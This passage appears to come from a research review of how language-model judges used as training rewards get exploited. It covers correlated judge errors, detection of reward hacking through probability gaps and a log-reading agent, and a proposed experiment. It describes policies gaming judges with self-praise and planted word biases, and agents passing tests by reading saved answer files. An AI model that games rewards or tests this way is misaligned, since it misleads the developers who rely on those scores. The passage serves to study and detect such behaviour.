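These figures probably overstate how often the judges were mistaken. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the result was similar when the judges chose the better of two responses, a task closer to judging a policy's outputs. There, the panel was worth 2.0 votes.

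*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also used pairs of responses and found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Ignoring the dependence between judges can change a study's conclusion. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

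Choosing dissimilar judges should help somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average for different models was 0.24.

A second judge is less likely to catch the first judge's errors than its ordinary accuracy suggests, which matters for a trained policy because training favours responses that the first judge overrates. The judges in Kohli's main test were wrong about 32% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.391, so when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 59% of the time. For a trained policy, that rate could be lower if the policy exploits a quirk of one judge, or higher if it exploits a shared weakness such as a preference for long answers. A panel's rejection of a trained policy is therefore more informative than its approval.

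Models can agree with each other more than they agree with people, as the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues shows. On the untrained policy's answers, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. Compared with medical and scientific experts, the panel's unanimous rejections scored only about 80 out of 100. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but experts clearly don't always agree with a unanimous panel.

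### A judge that matched people on a small sample

Developers can compare a judge with people before relying on it, but a small sample can mislead them. Wahi adjusted the instructions of a judge that rates code from 1 to 5 until it gave the same score as senior engineers on 12 of 15 software directories (80%). With the same instructions, the judge matched the reference scores on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If those 12 matches held up, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

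Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, meaning that the instructions fitted those 15 directories better than code in general. At least two other explanations are possible. People scored only the first 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the mismatches may be that model's errors. The first sample was also small. Even for an untuned judge, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 52% to 96%.

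The calibration sample also needs to include responses from the trained policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A judge's ratings may therefore match people's ratings of the starting policy's pages but not of the pages the policy writes after training with that judge.

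### Human raters and held-out qualities

The best available evidence on clarity, relevance and design comes from human raters who don't know which model wrote a response or which reward trained it. Their ratings avoid the mistakes that language models share. But people disagree too, as the maintainers in METR's study did about human patches, so a low score for the trained policy means little by itself. The same people also need to rate the starting policy for comparison.

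People agree more when the question is specific. To check when hacking began in the *CHERRL* runs, five of the paper's authors labelled a defined trick, such as self-praise, as absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 responses, without knowing the training step or the reward. Wang and colleagues report that two raters gave the same label 85.1% of the time on average. Agreement on overall quality would probably be lower, because recognising a trick that someone has already described is easier than noticing an unfamiliar fault.

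A held-out quality is one that no check, rubric or judge's instruction covers. For the bakery page, this could be whether the text stays on topic. The developer must choose it before training and not use it to select checkpoints or adjust the reward. Otherwise it becomes another target, even though it never appears in the reward formula.

Measurements that are not part of the reward can reveal large losses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a faulty mathematics checker in which a small Llama model's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Averages can hide losses, however. In another study they cite, models trained on their own majority answers stopped solving 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Researchers should therefore look at how ratings change on each request as well as on average.

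Wahi adds cases that no honest answer can pass. The idea came from a test that accidentally required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed it by reading saved answer files. They scored 100% on a set of contract tests where the same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. A developer could adapt this for judged rewards by asking the judge about a criterion that no page can meet and leaving the verdict out of the reward. If the judge marks the criterion as met more often as training proceeds, the policy has become better at exploiting the judge's leniency.

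### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues designed the self-internalization gap to show when a policy has stopped improving, without paying a panel. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are when the policy sees only the prompt:

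gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Both averages are per token. If they are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. As the gap approaches zero, the policy answers an ordinary prompt more as it would if the prompt included the rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's rubric score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end. The gap always peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score.

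Response length doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Answers lengthened more under the weak judges than under the strong ones, but the gap stopped closing only under the weak judges.

By the panel's measure, stopping at the gap's peak would have been only slightly better than stopping at the training judge's peak. For policies of three sizes trained with the weak medical judge, the panel score would have been at most 0.13% below its best at the gap's peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% below at the training judge's peak. The gap's practical advantage is that it shows the problem without a second judge.

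The gap doesn't measure qualities that the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model. A developer watching only the gap would have concluded that training was going well. A developer could replace the rubric with a description of an unscored quality, such as staying on topic, and watch whether that gap widens, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

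### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used *CHERRL* to test a different kind of warning. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent reads a training log that contains the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores at each step, but not the separate bonus for the planted bias. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a trick that might explain the change, counts how often the trick appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

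The table compares its estimates with each run's reference step and with estimates from Claude Code, a general coding agent, running an Opus model.

| Prompts and rewarded feature | Reference step | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, blessings | 68 | 75 | 90 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 86 | 110 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 151 |
| Instructions, special format | 301 | 383 | 121 |
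| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 |

The detection agent's errors add up to 120 steps, compared with 274 for Claude Code. Most of the detection agent's total comes from the special format, which spread so gradually that its start is hard to date. A simpler monitor that looked at samples from 16 fixed steps, one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The detection agent cost about 5 cents per run, and Claude Code with Opus cost about $1.56.

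The agent can date a change accurately and still misidentify it. A version that ran on another Qwen model dated the medical self-praise to within one step but labeled it a format template, so someone still has to read the responses that the agent cites.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two *CHERRL* runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias would be natural controls for measuring this. The tricks also left repeated words or structures that the agent could count. A page that gradually becomes less relevant may leave no such pattern, so the agent is better suited to finding new tricks than to confirming that a quality was kept.

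### An experiment that would separate the views

A direct test would be to train copies of the same policy on the same website requests, each with one of four rewards. C is 1 if a page passes its button tests and 0 otherwise, and J is a judge's layout score from 0 to 1. The four rewards are C alone, J alone, their average (C + J)/2, and the gated version C(1 + J)/2. Running each with and without a KL penalty makes eight conditions.

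With three random seeds per condition, the experiment needs 24 training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs each took about a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, so 24 similar runs would take roughly 14,000 processor-hours. Their runs included a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), but the medical answers still became longer and less relevant. The experiment should therefore use a penalty strong enough to keep the policy measurably closer to the reference model.

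Human raters would compare each trained policy's page with the starting policy's page for the same request, in random order and without knowing which was which. They would rate layout, which the judge scored, and the relevance of the text and readability of the code, which no reward scored. With 200 requests per trained policy, a true preference of 60% would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. The full study would take 4,800 comparisons, or 400 hours at five minutes each.

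The runs will learn at different speeds, and a policy that has barely changed will have kept most of its qualities. Raters should therefore see pages from the end of each run and also from checkpoints with equal pass rates on the button tests, where they exist.

| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Checks alone do little harm | With C alone, people rate layout, relevance and readability about the same as before training |
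| A rough score is better than none | People prefer the layout from the sum to that from C alone, and relevance and readability are no worse |
| The judge becomes the target | J rises under the sum and the gate, but people see no better layout, or relevance and readability fall further than with C alone |
| A gate protects the trusted score | The gated policy passes more button tests than the one trained on the sum, and its layout is at least as good |
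| Staying close preserves qualities | Under every reward, relevance and readability fall less with the KL penalty |

If people prefer the new layouts but find the text less relevant, the judge has protected the quality it scores while an unscored one has declined. Adding relevance to the rubric and repeating the run would then test whether broader scoring solves the problem or shifts the decline to another unscored quality.

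Under both the sum and the gate, only the judge's score affects the policy's updates once every page in a group passes the tests. If the judge has an exploitable weakness, layout should therefore deteriorate under both rewards late in training, when pages routinely pass. If layout keeps improving at that stage, sceptics would have to explain why the policy didn't exploit the judge.

### The closest published studies

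Several studies cover part of this design.

| Study | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The same policies trained on a check alone, a sum and a gate | The side rewards were fixed rules, and nobody rated the responses |
| Tao and colleagues | A checker alone, a reward model alone, weighted sums and bounded scores | Measured only whether answers were correct |
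| Weng and colleagues | A rubric reward with and without code checks | A model graded the writing |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Ratings of qualities that the rubric largely neglected | The judge supplied the whole reward, and models gave the ratings |
| Hong and colleagues | Training with and without a KL penalty | No judge in the reward, and only benchmarks as measures |
| METR | Blind reviews by experienced maintainers | Compared finished models, not rewards |

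Gupta and Joshi also describe *VeriGate*, which uses a model to score reasoning steps only when every attempt at a problem fails the check. When that model supplied the main reward, training led to reward hacking, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. *VeriGate* avoided this hacking. The comparison supports limiting a learned score's role, but it concerns correctness, which the checker already measures.

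Some of the missing evidence may not require new training. For example, if Tao and colleagues kept their trained models, people could compare the clarity of correct solutions from the models trained with the checker alone, with weighted sums and with HERO. The comparison would show whether a reward model added to improve correctness also changed how well the policy explains its answers.
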